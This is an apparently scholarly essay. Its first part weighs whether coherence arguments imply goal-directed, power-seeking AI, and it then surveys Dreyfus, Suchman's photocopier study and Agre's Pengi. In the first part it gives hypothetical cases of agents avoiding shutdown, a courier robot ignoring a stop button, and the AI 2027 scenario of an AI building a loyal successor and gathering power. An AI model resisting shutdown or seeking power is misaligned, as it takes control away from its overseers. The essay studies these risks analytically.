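Shah argues that the first part is necessary. An agent could be extremely good at satisfying a desire to act at random without looking ahead, and it would not be dangerous in this way. The remark about training is a good reason to believe the first part, and the second commenter expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But the remark is an added premise about how people train AI systems, and no theorem rules out the alternative.

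I think the second commenter is right about the logic and that the practical disagreement is small. The difference still matters to anyone designing an AI system, because an argument about training applies only to systems trained that way.

If "coherent" means effective at bringing about future outcomes, then coherent agents are goal-directed only because the premise is built into the definition. Money pump arguments don't support the premise, because they concern agents that do badly by their own preferences, whatever those preferences are about.

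Given the premise, the second part of the argument has some mathematical support. That part rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a version of this by assuming that extra resources let the agent achieve strictly more of what it values. The random robot doesn't meet this condition, because no amount of money would raise its score.

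Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proved that when rewards are chosen at random, a farsighted agent usually does best by keeping more final states within reach. Suppose a robot can go left into a room it can never leave, or right into a corridor with three such rooms. If we draw the four rooms' values independently from the same distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal three times out of four. If the room on the left stands for being switched off, most robots that choose optimally would avoid it.

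Developers don't choose rewards at random, though Turner thinks this makes little difference to what we can conclude from the result. The bigger limitation is that the example assigns values to rooms, and so assumes the robot has preferences about where it ends up.

### A force toward goals

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, another response to Shah, accepts the argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, proposed such a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She points out that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible. It shows that coherence never completely rules out a behavior, but coherence could still make some behaviors much more likely than others.

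Grace also argues that coherence depends on what happens inside an agent. For example, two parked cars might each have a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while in the other car one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

An AI assistant could have a similar conflict. It buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could explain this by supposing that the assistant likes to accept offers. But if it actually prefers its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently each time, it is wasting a dollar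 a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

This pressure could come from the agent itself, its makers, or competition with more coherent agents. Grace expects the reformed agent to resemble the original. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will more likely settle on twelve than come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort, just as one driver gets farther than two who keep taking turns steering toward different places. Grace concludes that reform generally makes agents more goal-directed and rarely produces anything like the twitching robot.

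The red-ball example is weaker than it looks. An agent that won't settle on a price within a range may have a preferential gap. Thornley and Petersen showed that such an agent can avoid sure losses by keeping track of its earlier options. The gym assistant is a better example because it actually loses money.

Grace admits not knowing how strong the force is. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices in Allais's puzzle. An agent that consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is under no internal pressure to change, though its owner may object. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they could have saved $2 by buying the first one. One commenter on Grace's essay added that people usually pursue several goals and accept less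 than the maximum of each. Obsessed or addicted people are more single-minded, but such behavior hasn't come to dominate human life.

### Health points

Shah replied that Grace's argument assumes the agent cares about something. Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly, which means having some drive toward something at least some of the time, and having them strongly, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence pressure could turn weak goals into strong ones. Shah accepted this, though he left open how large the effect is, but doubted the earlier inference that an intelligent system must have even weak goals. Shah's examples of systems that might not care about anything were a superintelligent expert system and the language model GPT-3.

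So the two largely agreed. Grace thought the force probably disappears in systems with no goal-directedness. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise describes some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goals, in systems that start out at least minimally goal-directed.

Ngo had a different objection, that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected-utility maximizer. Characters in computer games have health points and die when these run out. Someone could prove theorems about health points, for instance that it is always better to have more. Real people also die when they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, answered that it would be a great advance if someone proved that doctors should make emergency decisions as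 though each patient had health points. Ngo agreed that such a proof might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but he would not want the designer of an artificial liver to try to maximize health points.

This is a strong objection to the claim that agents reform themselves into expected-utility maximizers, but a weaker one to the simpler idea that conflicting drives waste effort, because we can tell that the couple in the car is arguing without assigning them any utilities. But Ngo also noticed that Grace's suggested test for an internal preference is whether it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That is almost exactly the definition of goal-directedness. Grace's force therefore acts on systems that are already goal-directed to some degree, as Shah said.

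### Demand, competition and training

Something else has to explain why an AI system would care about outcomes at all. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes names three arguments, from external competition, internal competition and training, and thinks all three point in the right direction. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes lists preferences about consequences among three apparent reasons for being less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the technical alignment problem.

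The simplest form of external competition is economic. Customers want systems that need little supervision, so developers train language models to stay on a task for longer and connect them to tools. Even a system that only answers questions can become part of an agent if someone keeps asking what it would do to reach a goal and then follows the answers. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem, and Shah also thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents. However, it is more informative about the goals that customers choose than about any goals of the system's own.

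Internal competition would occur among the parts of a single system. If only one part pursues a goal, it may gradually remove whatever gets in its way. When a reader suggested this, Shah answered that a proof would need some assumption about the rest of the system. Parts with long-term aims might win because they plan ahead, but other parts could ally against them, or training might reward quick results and strengthen the short-sighted parts.

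The argument from training on results seems to me the best of the three, since it applies even when nobody intends to give a system lasting goals. But training evaluates behavior, and a system can score well without caring about the results. Some researchers think that training instead produces shards, which are values that influence decisions only in certain contexts and that reinforcement strengthens or weakens. *ricraz's shortform*, Ngo's collection of notes, relays an account of how this might happen in a baby. The baby learns to turn around when the juice is behind it and to grab the juice when it is in front. Later it begins to plan crudely, favoring a movement because it expects the movement to bring the juice into view. Shards can therefore range from simple habits to something like agents, but according to an estimate that Ngo quotes, most of them optimize only in the sense that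 a thermostat does.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* extends this account beyond reinforcement learning. It describes intelligent decision making as executing computations that correlated with good performance in the past, and calls the consistent pursuit of a single utility function "anti-natural". That seems plausible for familiar situations but less convincing for long projects in which each obstacle is new, because stored habits don't tell a system how to handle obstacles it has never encountered. If developers train systems on many such projects, the training will favor whatever lets a system find new ways to reach the same result.

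### Coherent minds and coherent tasks

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn questioned whether capable AI systems will be coherent, meaning that they have a clear set of purposes that don't conflict or change from one moment to the next. The things people do to become more capable, such as earning money, befriending the powerful or taking courses, are quite different from the things they do to become more coherent, such as going on long walks to think about what they really want or taking psychedelic mushrooms. Some people spend their lives trying to become more coherent without accomplishing much else. A mind has limited time for thinking, so understanding itself competes with understanding the world. People and language models also begin with many learned heuristics that they can't inspect, and they have to act long before they could sort them out.

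The best reply was that completing some tasks requires coherence, whether or not having a mind does. A complicated project may need thousands of actions in different fields over several months. Anything that completes it has to direct all those actions at the same end, and so will behave more and more like an agent with that goal. 1a3orn found this argument more plausible but thought it shifted the question from the model to the whole process of finishing the project. That process must be coherent over time, but a model that does part of the work need not become so. The coherence might exist only within a single run of the model with one set of instructions, and another run could pursue a different goal.

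Another participant pointed out that people can be extremely coherent while playing chess or spending twenty minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers, and asked why a structure like that couldn't govern a whole mind. 1a3orn agreed that it could but saw no reason to expect it from training that doesn't aim for it. The other participant then imagined a robot controlled by two ferrets, one that wants to argue online and one that wants bagels. If the first drops a hundred bagels to argue, and the second sells the robot's phone to buy three, both get less than they could by cooperating. Like the pizza contract, this argument is weak because it assumes that each ferret already has a stable goal and can negotiate, which a habit can't do.

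Incoherence isn't much protection either, because a system that keeps changing its goals can do a lot of damage along the way. One participant cited *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI system has many conflicting heuristics and can't decide which of them are its real goals. It postpones the question and designs a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for the first system. The first system starts gathering power before it has settled on its own goals.

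### Caring about actions, or about one domain

An agent can care about how it acts as well as about results. Suppose a courier robot values only a delivered parcel, at 10. If an operator presses the stop button halfway through a delivery, stopping is worth 0 to the robot and ignoring the button is worth 10, so it keeps going. If the robot also places a value of 15 on stopping when told to, it will stop, and it will deliver parcels as well as before as long as nobody presses the button.

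The exact preference matters, because a robot that values the number of stop commands it obeys over its lifetime has a reason to get people to press the button repeatedly. Like the robot that wants to twitch as much as possible, it cares about the future. To avoid this, the robot has to care about what it is doing at that moment. In another online discussion about coherence, commenters argued more generally that arguments for resource-seeking apply to preferences about any stretch of the future, and begin to fail only when preferences about immediate actions are stronger. Even then, developers would have to be able to give the system those preferences and keep them from changing.

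Preferences can also be narrow. A system whose preferences cover only a game or one company's accounts could become excellent at its work without trying to shape the rest of the world, and customers who want only that work would have no reason to pay for more. Someone could also build a general system that proposes plans for people to carry out, or one that judges a plan partly by whether it defers to a person. Such systems may predict that more power would help them without organizing their behavior around getting it, as is true of many capable people.

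Whether these systems can compete depends on the work. In the discussion of Shah's essay, one critic doubted that people could do a large part of the planning without falling behind fully autonomous systems. The critic also thought that powerful goal-directed agents might be necessary to defend against dangerous ones. I don't see much of a disadvantage in bookkeeping, but when a system runs a business against fast competitors, waiting for a person to approve every plan could be a large one, and so could a strong preference against certain actions.

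### The case for risk without the theorem

Shah says the critique is about "constraining the types of valid arguments" for worrying about goal-directed systems, and does not think it shows that AI is safe. It rules out the argument that a system will have dangerous goals simply because it is very intelligent and satisfies the axioms. The arguments from economic demand, competition and training remain, as does Grace's argument about systems that already have weak goals. Shah later came to think it more likely that reinforcement learning with large neural networks could produce very powerful AI, and so became more inclined to expect goal-directed systems.

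These arguments apply to some AI systems much more than to others. Suppose one developer trains a system on single answers, and another trains one on months-long projects and grades only the results. The second developer has much more reason to ask whether its system will work around people who try to stop it. The coherence argument can't explain this difference, because its only condition is that a system be sufficiently capable, and both systems might meet it.

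## The phenomenological and ethnographic case against the planner

In the window story, the planner started with three operators and a few statements about the world, all of which it needed. The programmer had already left out the color of the walls, the weight of the box and the reason anyone wanted the window closed. Critics of the planning model thought that picking out what matters is a large part of acting intelligently, and that the model left this to the programmer.

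Hubert Dreyfus argued against the planning model on philosophical grounds. Lucy Suchman, who had Dreyfus on her thesis committee, based her critique on recordings of people trying to use a machine whose designers had followed that model.

### Four assumptions

In the early 1960s, Dreyfus taught theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete. His brother Stuart worked on computers at the RAND Corporation, and RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, calls the resulting report the first detailed critique of AI. Dreyfus concluded that the programs could solve some types of problems but offered no insight into intelligence. RAND released the report in 1965 despite Newell and Simon's objections. That year, Simon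 predicted that by 1985 computers would be able to do any task that people could.

Dreyfus drew on phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that starts from how people experience the world, and especially on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He attributed four assumptions to AI researchers:

- Biological: the brain runs a symbol-processing system, much as a computer's hardware runs a program.
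- Psychological: human thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to formal rules.
- Epistemological: rules and definitions that don't depend on context can express everything people understand.
- Ontological: the world, as far as people can know it, consists of definite elements that are independent of one another.

Dreyfus thought that psychology and neuroscience had produced no good evidence for the biological and psychological assumptions, but no conclusive evidence against them either. Refuting them wouldn't have been enough, because some researchers, including Marvin Minsky, didn't claim that their programs thought the way people do. If rules can express what people know, a program could match human behavior even if people don't think by following rules. So Dreyfus directed his main argument at the epistemological assumption.

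### A rule for applying the rule

Someone who knows that fire is hot can use this knowledge at the right moment, for example by moving a curtain away from a candle. A program that stores the same fact as a rule must also determine when the rule applies. According to Brey, Dreyfus thought this requirement leads to an infinite regress.

Suppose a program has to interpret the word "hot," with one rule for the meaning "high in temperature" and another for "peppery." Both rules match the word, so the program needs a further rule for choosing between them, such as "pick the second meaning if the text has mentioned a peppery dish." But a text about Mexican food may also include a warning that the plate is hot. The further rule then needs a rule for exceptions, and someone can think of a text where the exception rule fails too. The programmer could instead try to write every possible context into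 the original rules, but there seems to be no end to the contexts either.

Suchman takes a similar case from the linguist John Gumperz. One secretary asks another whether she is going to be there for ten minutes, and the other tells her to go ahead and take her break. We could explain this with a rule that a question about a co-worker's plans, asked in an office around break time, is a request to cover for the person asking. Gumperz points out that such a rule is too narrow to cover many other situations and still not specific enough to predict the answer.

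The regress doesn't prove that rules can't work. A computer doesn't need a rule for applying its last rule, because at some point the hardware just carries out an operation. The brain is finite too, so some finite mechanism must be able to interpret "hot." The examples support a narrower conclusion, that people who write rules without reference to context will keep meeting cases their rules get wrong. Brey wrote in 2001 that a misspelled word could halt a computer. Language models now handle misspelled and ambiguous words easily, but nobody wrote them a list of rules for doing so.

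### Locked keys and a hammer

Dreyfus expected rules to work well in artificial worlds such as tic-tac-toe, formal logic and, to some extent, chess. The goal in these worlds is fixed, and an X is an X whatever surrounds it. Ordinary problems are less clearly defined. Suppose someone locks their keys in the car outside a supermarket. STRIPS would need a goal before it could start, but the right goal isn't obvious. The driver doesn't need to get the keys out if a friend can bring a spare set, and doesn't need the car at all if getting home quickly matters most. STRIPS would also need a list of the relevant facts. A slightly open window, a wire hanger lying in the street or a previous owner who may have kept a key becomes relevant only once the driver starts looking for a solution. The driver has to keep redefining the problem, which can take more skill than solving it once it is clearly defined.

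Heidegger's hammer example concerns how things become relevant. To a carpenter at work, a hammer is something for driving nails. If an intruder breaks in, the same hammer is a weapon. In both cases, the situation already makes some things stand out and suggests what to do with them. The carpenter does not first notice the hammer's shape and weight and then work out what it is good for. Similarly, a chess grandmaster sees threats and opportunities on the board without first listing the pieces and their legal moves.

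Dreyfus, following Heidegger, would say that an engineer who adds missing facts, rules or values to the model only gives it more items whose relevance something has to determine. The engineer might add the fact that hammers drive nails, a rule about intruders, and a number for how valuable it is to have a hammer at hand. A hammer's weight matters for driving a nail, hitting an intruder, loading a shelf and paying for postage, but storing the weight doesn't help the machine recognize which of these it is dealing with. Storing a number for the hammer's value has the same problem, because a hammer is worth having during some activities and not others. The carpenter starts from the activity and notices separate facts about the hammer only later, if at all.

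Dreyfus calls what makes this possible the background, meaning the skills, habits and shared practices that make some features of a situation matter before any deliberation. AI researchers in the 1970s tried to supply it as a body of knowledge. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed scripts, which are standard sequences of actions for situations such as eating in a restaurant or attending a birthday party, each with its usual obstacles and remedies. According to Suchman, Schank and Abelson said little about what happens when one script interrupts another. But that is when an agent most needs to work out which situation it is in.

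Suchman also doubts that the background is a list of beliefs. She borrows Dreyfus's example of someone who dashes out of an office. If we asked whether they had believed the floor continued beyond the door, they would say yes, although they hadn't thought about the floor at all. Suchman argues that people may produce such an assumption when someone asks them to explain an action, and that we have no particular reason to think it was in their minds beforehand.

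The sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation on the left side of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. The more accuracy he demanded, the more they had to write, because every explanation relied on things that also needed explaining. When he told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and said the task was impossible.

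Suchman's main objection is that researchers had no method for deciding what belonged on the list, apart from making further ad hoc judgments of relevance. She accepts that the length of the list alone would be only a practical difficulty. This is a good objection to programs that depend on such a list. But Garfinkel's exercise shows only that people can't finish describing what they understand, which doesn't rule out a machine having the same understanding in a form other than a description.

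### Does intelligence need a body?

Dreyfus also argued, following Merleau-Ponty, that intelligence requires a body. Brey finds this claim unclear. If it means that intelligence is located throughout the body, it could be true of catching a ball, which may depend on a loop of nerves, senses and muscles. But it is implausible for calculation, because people who lose limbs or become paralyzed can still think abstractly.

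The claim is more believable if it means that intelligence can develop only with a body. Children first use numbers to count objects around them, and abstract reasoning may grow out of abilities such as grouping things and anticipating the effects of an action. Brey thinks Dreyfus leans toward this view. Even if this view is right about children, a machine might acquire abstract reasoning in some other way.

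### A photocopier that was too complicated

Suchman's study began with customers' complaints that a large Xerox photocopier was "too complicated." Xerox was selling the machine around 1980 with an advertisement in which a figure in a white lab coat assured customers that they only had to press the green button. Customer service managers brought the problem to Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where Suchman, a doctoral student in anthropology, was working. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 second edition of her book, Suchman recalls that she persuaded her colleagues to install one of the copiers at the center and filmed co-workers trying to use it. They were scientists and engineers, so a general lack of technical knowledge couldn't explain their difficulties.

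Suchman's colleagues then used the planning model to build a computer-based help system for the copier, and she filmed a second series of people using the system. All were first-time users, and some were eminent computer scientists. Suchman gave them copying tasks that she knew caused trouble for new users and left them alone with the machine. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because two people doing a job together have to tell each other what they think is happening, and the researcher can listen.

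She chose video over interviews because people's recollections leave out the passing details she wanted to study. Her own notes had not been enough either. Before filming, she had spent about 20 hours watching new users in ordinary offices and had been as confused by the machine as they were.

The help system worked much like STRIPS. The user answered on-screen questions about the original document and the copies they wanted. The system used the answers to select a plan, which it displayed as a series of instructions. It started with the last step, checked whether that step's requirements were met, and worked backward until it found the earliest action the user still had to take.

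The system could check the requirements only against the machine's own state. It could detect that someone had closed a cover, put paper in a tray or pressed a button on the screen, but not what the users were saying, what they were looking at or what was printed on a page. Suchman therefore divided her transcripts into four columns: what the users did that the machine couldn't detect, what they did that it could detect, what the machine showed them, and the designers' reason for that response.

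The table uses those columns to describe two people who wanted four copies of a document with three loose pages. The instructions were to put all the pages in the copier's document handler. The pair seem not to have read this, and they loaded one page at a time, as people did on older copiers.

| Users, not detectable | Users, detectable | What the machine showed | Designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
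| They plan to copy the pages one by one | They put one page in the handler | An instruction to press Start | The document is in place |
| One of them asks whether it has made four of the first page | They press Start | Four copies, and an instruction to remove the original | The job is complete |
| They get ready to copy the second page | They take out the first page | An instruction to remove the copies | The user is clearing the machine |
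| They wait for the machine to let them go on | They put in the second page | The instruction to remove the original again | There is still a document in the handler |

Anyone who knew the copier would have recognized the mistake when one of the users asked about the first page. But the system could not detect the question, and one page in the handler satisfied the same requirement as three. The users took each new instruction as a sign that they were doing the right thing. By the end, they were waiting for the machine to continue, which it couldn't do until they emptied the handler.

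### One job, tried again

A longer breakdown occurred when two people tried to copy a journal two-sided. The copier could make two-sided copies automatically only from loose sheets in the document handler. To copy anything bound, the user first had to open a part called the Bound Document Aid, lay the pages on the glass one at a time, and make a loose master copy to put in the handler.

Early in the job, the pair realized that the journal's pages were larger than standard paper, so they asked for a reduction and started again. The system skipped the instructions about opening the copier and placing the journal, and went straight to Start. It had no record of the first attempt and couldn't detect whether there was anything on the glass, but the closed cover satisfied the requirement that mattered. The pair didn't notice that the system had behaved differently this time.

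They finished the master copy and went on to make the two-sided copies. Then the trouble began.

1. The copies come out with their pages in the wrong order. The system can't detect this. The users decide to repeat the job and leave their description of it unchanged, as two-sided copies of a bound document.
2. The display shows the instruction to open the Bound Document Aid. The users have already made their master copy, so they wait for the system to skip ahead as it did before.
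3. Eight seconds pass without a change. They begin to suspect that the machine is waiting for them, and wonder whether to change the job description.
4. They open the description, decide that it is correct and tell the system to proceed. The same instruction appears.
5. They try to trick the machine by opening and closing the Bound Document Aid without copying anything. The display moves forward one step and then goes back.
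6. One of them realizes that they don't need to copy a bound document any more, because they have already done so. They change the answer to "Is it bound?" to "no," and the system selects a plan for loose sheets.

The original job description still matched the users' overall goal of copying a journal, but it no longer matched what they had to do next. They knew this because they remembered making the master copy. The system had no record of this, and the machine's current state didn't reveal it. Suchman points out in a footnote that their trick could have worked. If they had opened and closed the document cover inside the Bound Document Aid, the system would have responded as though they had copied the page.

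The users had interpreted the machine as they would a person. In conversation, a new remark usually implies that the last one was understood, and a long silence suggests that something is missing. A repeated request can mean "do it again" or "you did it wrong." On the copier it could also mean that the user had accidentally undone an earlier step. Some users closed the whole Bound Document Aid when the instruction was to close the small cover inside it. This returned the machine to an earlier state, so it displayed the instruction to open the Aid again. Because conversations don't return to an earlier state like this, the users at first took the old instruction for a new one and thought they were making progress.

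People can find meaning even in replies that have none. *Situated Actions* (1985), a chapter of Suchman's thesis, describes an experiment in which Garfinkel invited students to ask a counselor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counselor answered at random. The students still found consistent advice in the answers, and when two conflicted, they assumed that the counselor had learned more in between or had some deeper purpose. The copier's users interpreted the machine's responses in the same way, which is one reason a mistake could go unnoticed for so long.

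### Plans as maps

Suchman opens her thesis with two navigators described by the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course before setting out and tries to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, the navigator changes the plan before acting. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. The Trukese navigator can point toward the destination at any moment but can't describe the course.

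Suchman claims that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning comes before it. The European navigator still has to steer a particular boat through particular waves that aren't on the chart. Suchman calls this situated action, meaning action that depends essentially on its material and social circumstances.

In this account a plan is a resource that people use along with whatever else the situation provides. Suchman compares it to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the detail because the traveler can also look at the land, but the traveler has to look at both to work out how they correspond. A plan can likewise be vague because the person using it can look around. The copier's designers had to make their instructions general enough for any user and any document, and they relied on the user to work out what "all of your originals" referred to. When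 users got this wrong, the system couldn't correct them because it couldn't see the papers.

Suchman concludes that plans and goals "simply re-state the problem" of what determines rational action. In an example she takes from the AI researcher James Allen, turning on a light usually means flipping a switch, but in the basement it may mean tightening the bulb, and in an old house it may mean hitting the wall. If we say that someone hit the wall because they planned to turn on the light, we have said that they had a purpose and that hitting the wall served it, but we haven't explained how they recognized that hitting the wall was the thing to do in that house.

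The remark is too strong if it applies to every plan. The plan "push, climb, close" rules out many other sequences, and anyone who sees it in advance can predict roughly what the robot will do. But the plan doesn't explain how a robot or a person recognizes a suitable box, finds a stable place for it and notices that it has begun to tip. Whether the plan succeeds depends partly on those abilities.

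Suchman also explains when people do stop to plan, drawing on Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger. If someone hands a blind man a cane, he can describe it as light, smooth and about three feet long. Once he starts walking with it, he is aware of the curb, not the cane. If the cane breaks, he has to think about it again, and may consider what to do and in what order. This kind of deliberation begins when a smooth activity runs into trouble, and it relies on all the skills that still work.

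### Objections

The most common objection is that people do plan and their plans guide them. They book flights months ahead and then catch them, and they write shopping lists and then buy the food. Suchman invites this objection by claiming that plans are a product of our reasoning about action, not the mechanism that generates action. Her claim is false if it means that plans have no influence on what people do.

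Suchman doesn't need such a strong claim. *The New Media Reader*, an anthology with a chapter from the book, points out that she neither denies that plans exist nor asks AI researchers to reject them. She argues that plans are products of situated action and resources for it, but don't control it.

The second edition makes this clearer. Suchman left the original text almost unchanged because she thought its argument still held, but added footnotes about wording that had caused problems she hadn't foreseen. She restates her main point as the claim that plans, instructions and all other descriptions of what someone should do presuppose actions they can't fully specify. A new chapter, *Plans, Scripts, and Other Ordering Devices*, adds that planning is itself a situated activity, which people carry out at a particular time and place, with particular tools. On this view, a plan is an artifact,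 like a chart or a timetable, and researchers can study how people make it, argue over it and try to keep their actions in line with it.

An example from the philosopher John Searle, which Suchman used in the original study, shows how much guidance this allows. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man comes home with pork chops instead of bacon, he has made a mistake that he can't correct by changing the list, whereas the detective can correct a mistake in his own list by crossing out a word. So the shopper's list guides him by setting a standard for what he brings home. But it doesn't specify which aisle to try first or how to choose between two brands of butter, and a record of the finished shopping would also leave out these details.

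This version of the claim is much easier to accept, and it brings Suchman closer to the planner's designers, who had already separated planning from execution and written PLANEX to deal with surprises. The two sides still disagree about whether execution is a minor supplement to the plan or most of the achievement.

Another objection is that the study covers only beginners, and only one machine. An experienced operator might have followed the same instructions without difficulty. Suchman chose beginners because the designers intended the system to be self-explanatory to first-time users, and because a beginner's troubles reveal work that an expert does too smoothly for anyone to notice. In 2007 she described the study as being about "exercises in instructed action" rather than about how people operate machines during ordinary office work. That is a reasonable defense of her aim, but it means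 the recordings can't show how often plans fail in general.

The study also doesn't separate the faults of planning from the faults of a system with few sensors and no memory. If the copier had kept a record that the master copy was finished, its plan could have started at the right place. Suchman admits that a simple test for more than one page might have caught the error with the loose sheets. She replies that an observer learns what users intend from what they say, and that a test is only a substitute for this. The designers would also have had to foresee the mistake to write the test. This is a good reply to the suggestion that a few more checks would have solved the problem. It is less convincing against a system that can follow the conversation, watch the users and remember what they did, because such a system would have most of the evidence Suchman had.

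Dreyfus's account of skill has a different weakness. It relies on people's experience of what they do, which may be a poor guide to how they do it. A carpenter's brain may follow rules that the carpenter isn't aware of. To explain Dreyfus's view that people respond to situations without deliberating, Brey compares them to the eye, whose pupil adjusts automatically to light. But nobody can feel how the pupil does this, so the comparison also shows how little experience reveals about a mechanism. The objection doesn't apply to the rule regress, because that argument concerns what programmers can write down. It does apply to Suchman's use of the blind man's cane, but largely not to her recordings, which capture what people said and did at the time.

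The cognitive scientist Ivan Leudar raised what may be the most important objection to Suchman's 1987 book in *Book reviews*. He accepted its criticism of theories in which internal representations alone drive action, and thought the concept of situated action seemed right. But he wanted to know how situated actions come to be rational without deliberation. Listing examples of such actions doesn't explain this, and neither does the answer that people "just do it." Suchman called situated action a reformulation of the problem and a research program, not a finished theory. The people who built the game-playing program Pengi and Rodney Brooks's robots went further by trying to make machines that acted sensibly without first forming a plan.

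## Programs that act without plans, and the symbolic reply

Philip Agre and David Chapman were graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when they wrote Pengi, a program that plays the video game Pengo. In *Pengi* (1987), they accepted that people often make and follow plans, but they thought that people also decide what to do from moment to moment, and that this matters more than planning. The program was their attempt to build a machine that did only this. They credited Suchman with introducing them to the sociology behind her study.

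### Four moves without a plan

A Pengo player moves a penguin around a board of ice cubes while bees fly generally toward the penguin, with random changes of direction. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it, but the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube into it. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits another cube. A player who decides to go behind a cube and kick it at a bee will often find that the bee has moved or that another bee has kicked the cube away.

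*The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) describes how Pengi works. Its visual system has about twenty operations, such as finding a bee, checking whether two objects line up and checking whether the space between them is empty. It also has six markers, which work like fingers on the screen and can follow moving objects. The rest of Pengi is mainly a circuit of several hundred logic gates. The circuit takes the results of the visual operations and produces signals for the joystick and button, as well as the next requests to the visual system. It has no memory, except that the visual system's last results stay available for one more cycle.

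Pengi's best trick takes four steps. Suppose no cube lines up with the bee, but kicking one to the right would make it slide into another cube and stop directly above the bee.

1. The visual system finds this arrangement, and the circuit sends the penguin to the left side of the first cube.
2. The penguin is now next to the cube, so it kicks the cube to the right.
3. The cube now lines up with the bee, with nothing in between, so the penguin goes to the top of the cube.
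4. The penguin, the cube and the bee are now in line, so the penguin kicks the cube down at the bee.

Pengi makes the last kick because of where things are, whereas a program with a stored plan would make it because it had finished step 3. Pengi would do the same if a bee had happened to kick the cube into that position. If the bee flies off after step 2, Pengi has no plan to repair and responds to the new arrangement. It can also abandon the trick when a better opportunity comes up. The program that supervised Shakey's plans could check whether a plan would still work, but Agre points out that this kind of monitoring doesn't reveal when a different plan would be better.

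Pengi does look ahead in a limited way. To find where a cube will stop, it slides a marker across the empty space on the screen until the marker hits something. It can do this without a model of the board because the board is in front of it. Agre concedes that the line between this and running a simulation isn't sharp.

Agre rated Pengi as "a little better than I am" at the game, which meant that it won from time to time and usually put up a good fight. Chapman, an expert player, used tactics that he and Agre couldn't describe well enough to build into the program. Pengi also did silly things in situations they hadn't wired it for. Its simulated vision read the positions of objects from the game's data instead of working them out from a picture. Pengi is therefore evidence about how a program can choose actions once it has perceived the scene, though perceiving the scene may be harder.

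### The bee that is chasing me

Pengi represents things by their role for the player, such as the-bee-I-am-attacking or the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking. Agre calls this deictic representation. A conventional program would instead give every object on the board a name, such as BEE-34, and track where each one is. One of Pengi's rules concerns the bee on the other side of the ice cube next to the penguin. If that bee is closer to the cube than the penguin is, the bee could kick the cube first, so the penguin should get out of the way. The rule applies to any bee in that position, so Pengi doesn't need to identify which bee it is.

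This saves a lot of work. With 10 bees and 100 ice cubes, a general rule about a bee and a cube could apply to 1,000 pairs, but Pengi's circuit checks only the pair its markers are on. The visual system still has to put the markers in the right places, and Agre found that the hardest part of building the circuit was deciding which of several urgent questions to use the visual operations to answer first.

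Roles also have a disadvantage, which Agre illustrates with a mistake of his own. At an outdoor café he put his coffee mug on his newspaper to stop it from blowing away. When he picked up the mug to take a sip, the newspaper blew away. The mug was both his cup and his paperweight, and he hadn't connected the two roles.

Someone might object that a player needs to keep track of one especially dangerous bee. Agre replies that people can hardly do this either when the monsters in a game all look alike, and that they usually track a particular thing by marking it or keeping it in a special place. This is a fair reply about bees, but a nurse who gives the same drug to two patients has to know which of them has already had it, even though both patients have the same role.

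### Directions to the subway

If an agent can act sensibly without a plan, the purpose of plans is less obvious. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, contrast two answers. The first treats a plan as a program, which a simple mechanism carries out exactly, returning to the planner when something goes wrong. In the second, a plan is a communication, more like advice, which an intelligent user has to interpret and can combine with whatever else is available in the situation.

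They give four reasons to doubt that plans are programs. Finding a correct plan can take an impossible amount of computation, as Chapman had proved for some kinds of planning. Other people and events change the world while the agent carries out the plan. A mechanism that can't fill in details needs a plan that specifies all of them. Finally, a robot can follow an instruction to put block A on block B only if it can tell which block is A. That is easy if every object has a bar code, but luggage in an airport and cars in a parking lot can take work to tell apart.

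To illustrate plans as communication, Agre and Chapman gave three people directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions were one sentence: go left out of the door and down to the end of the street, cross straight over Essex Street, go left up the hill, and take the first right. The directions didn't mention that Essex Street had no sign at that corner, that a fence forced a short detour, or that the entrance to a parking lot came before the first right. The missing sign bothered all three walkers, but they found the station without difficulty.

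Agre and Chapman also filmed pairs of people playing video games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left immediately, but might wait for a doorway or first turn right to shoot a monster that would otherwise attack from behind. If the only possible turn was right, the player might assume the partner had mixed up left and right, and turn right. Both players treated all of these responses as following the instruction.

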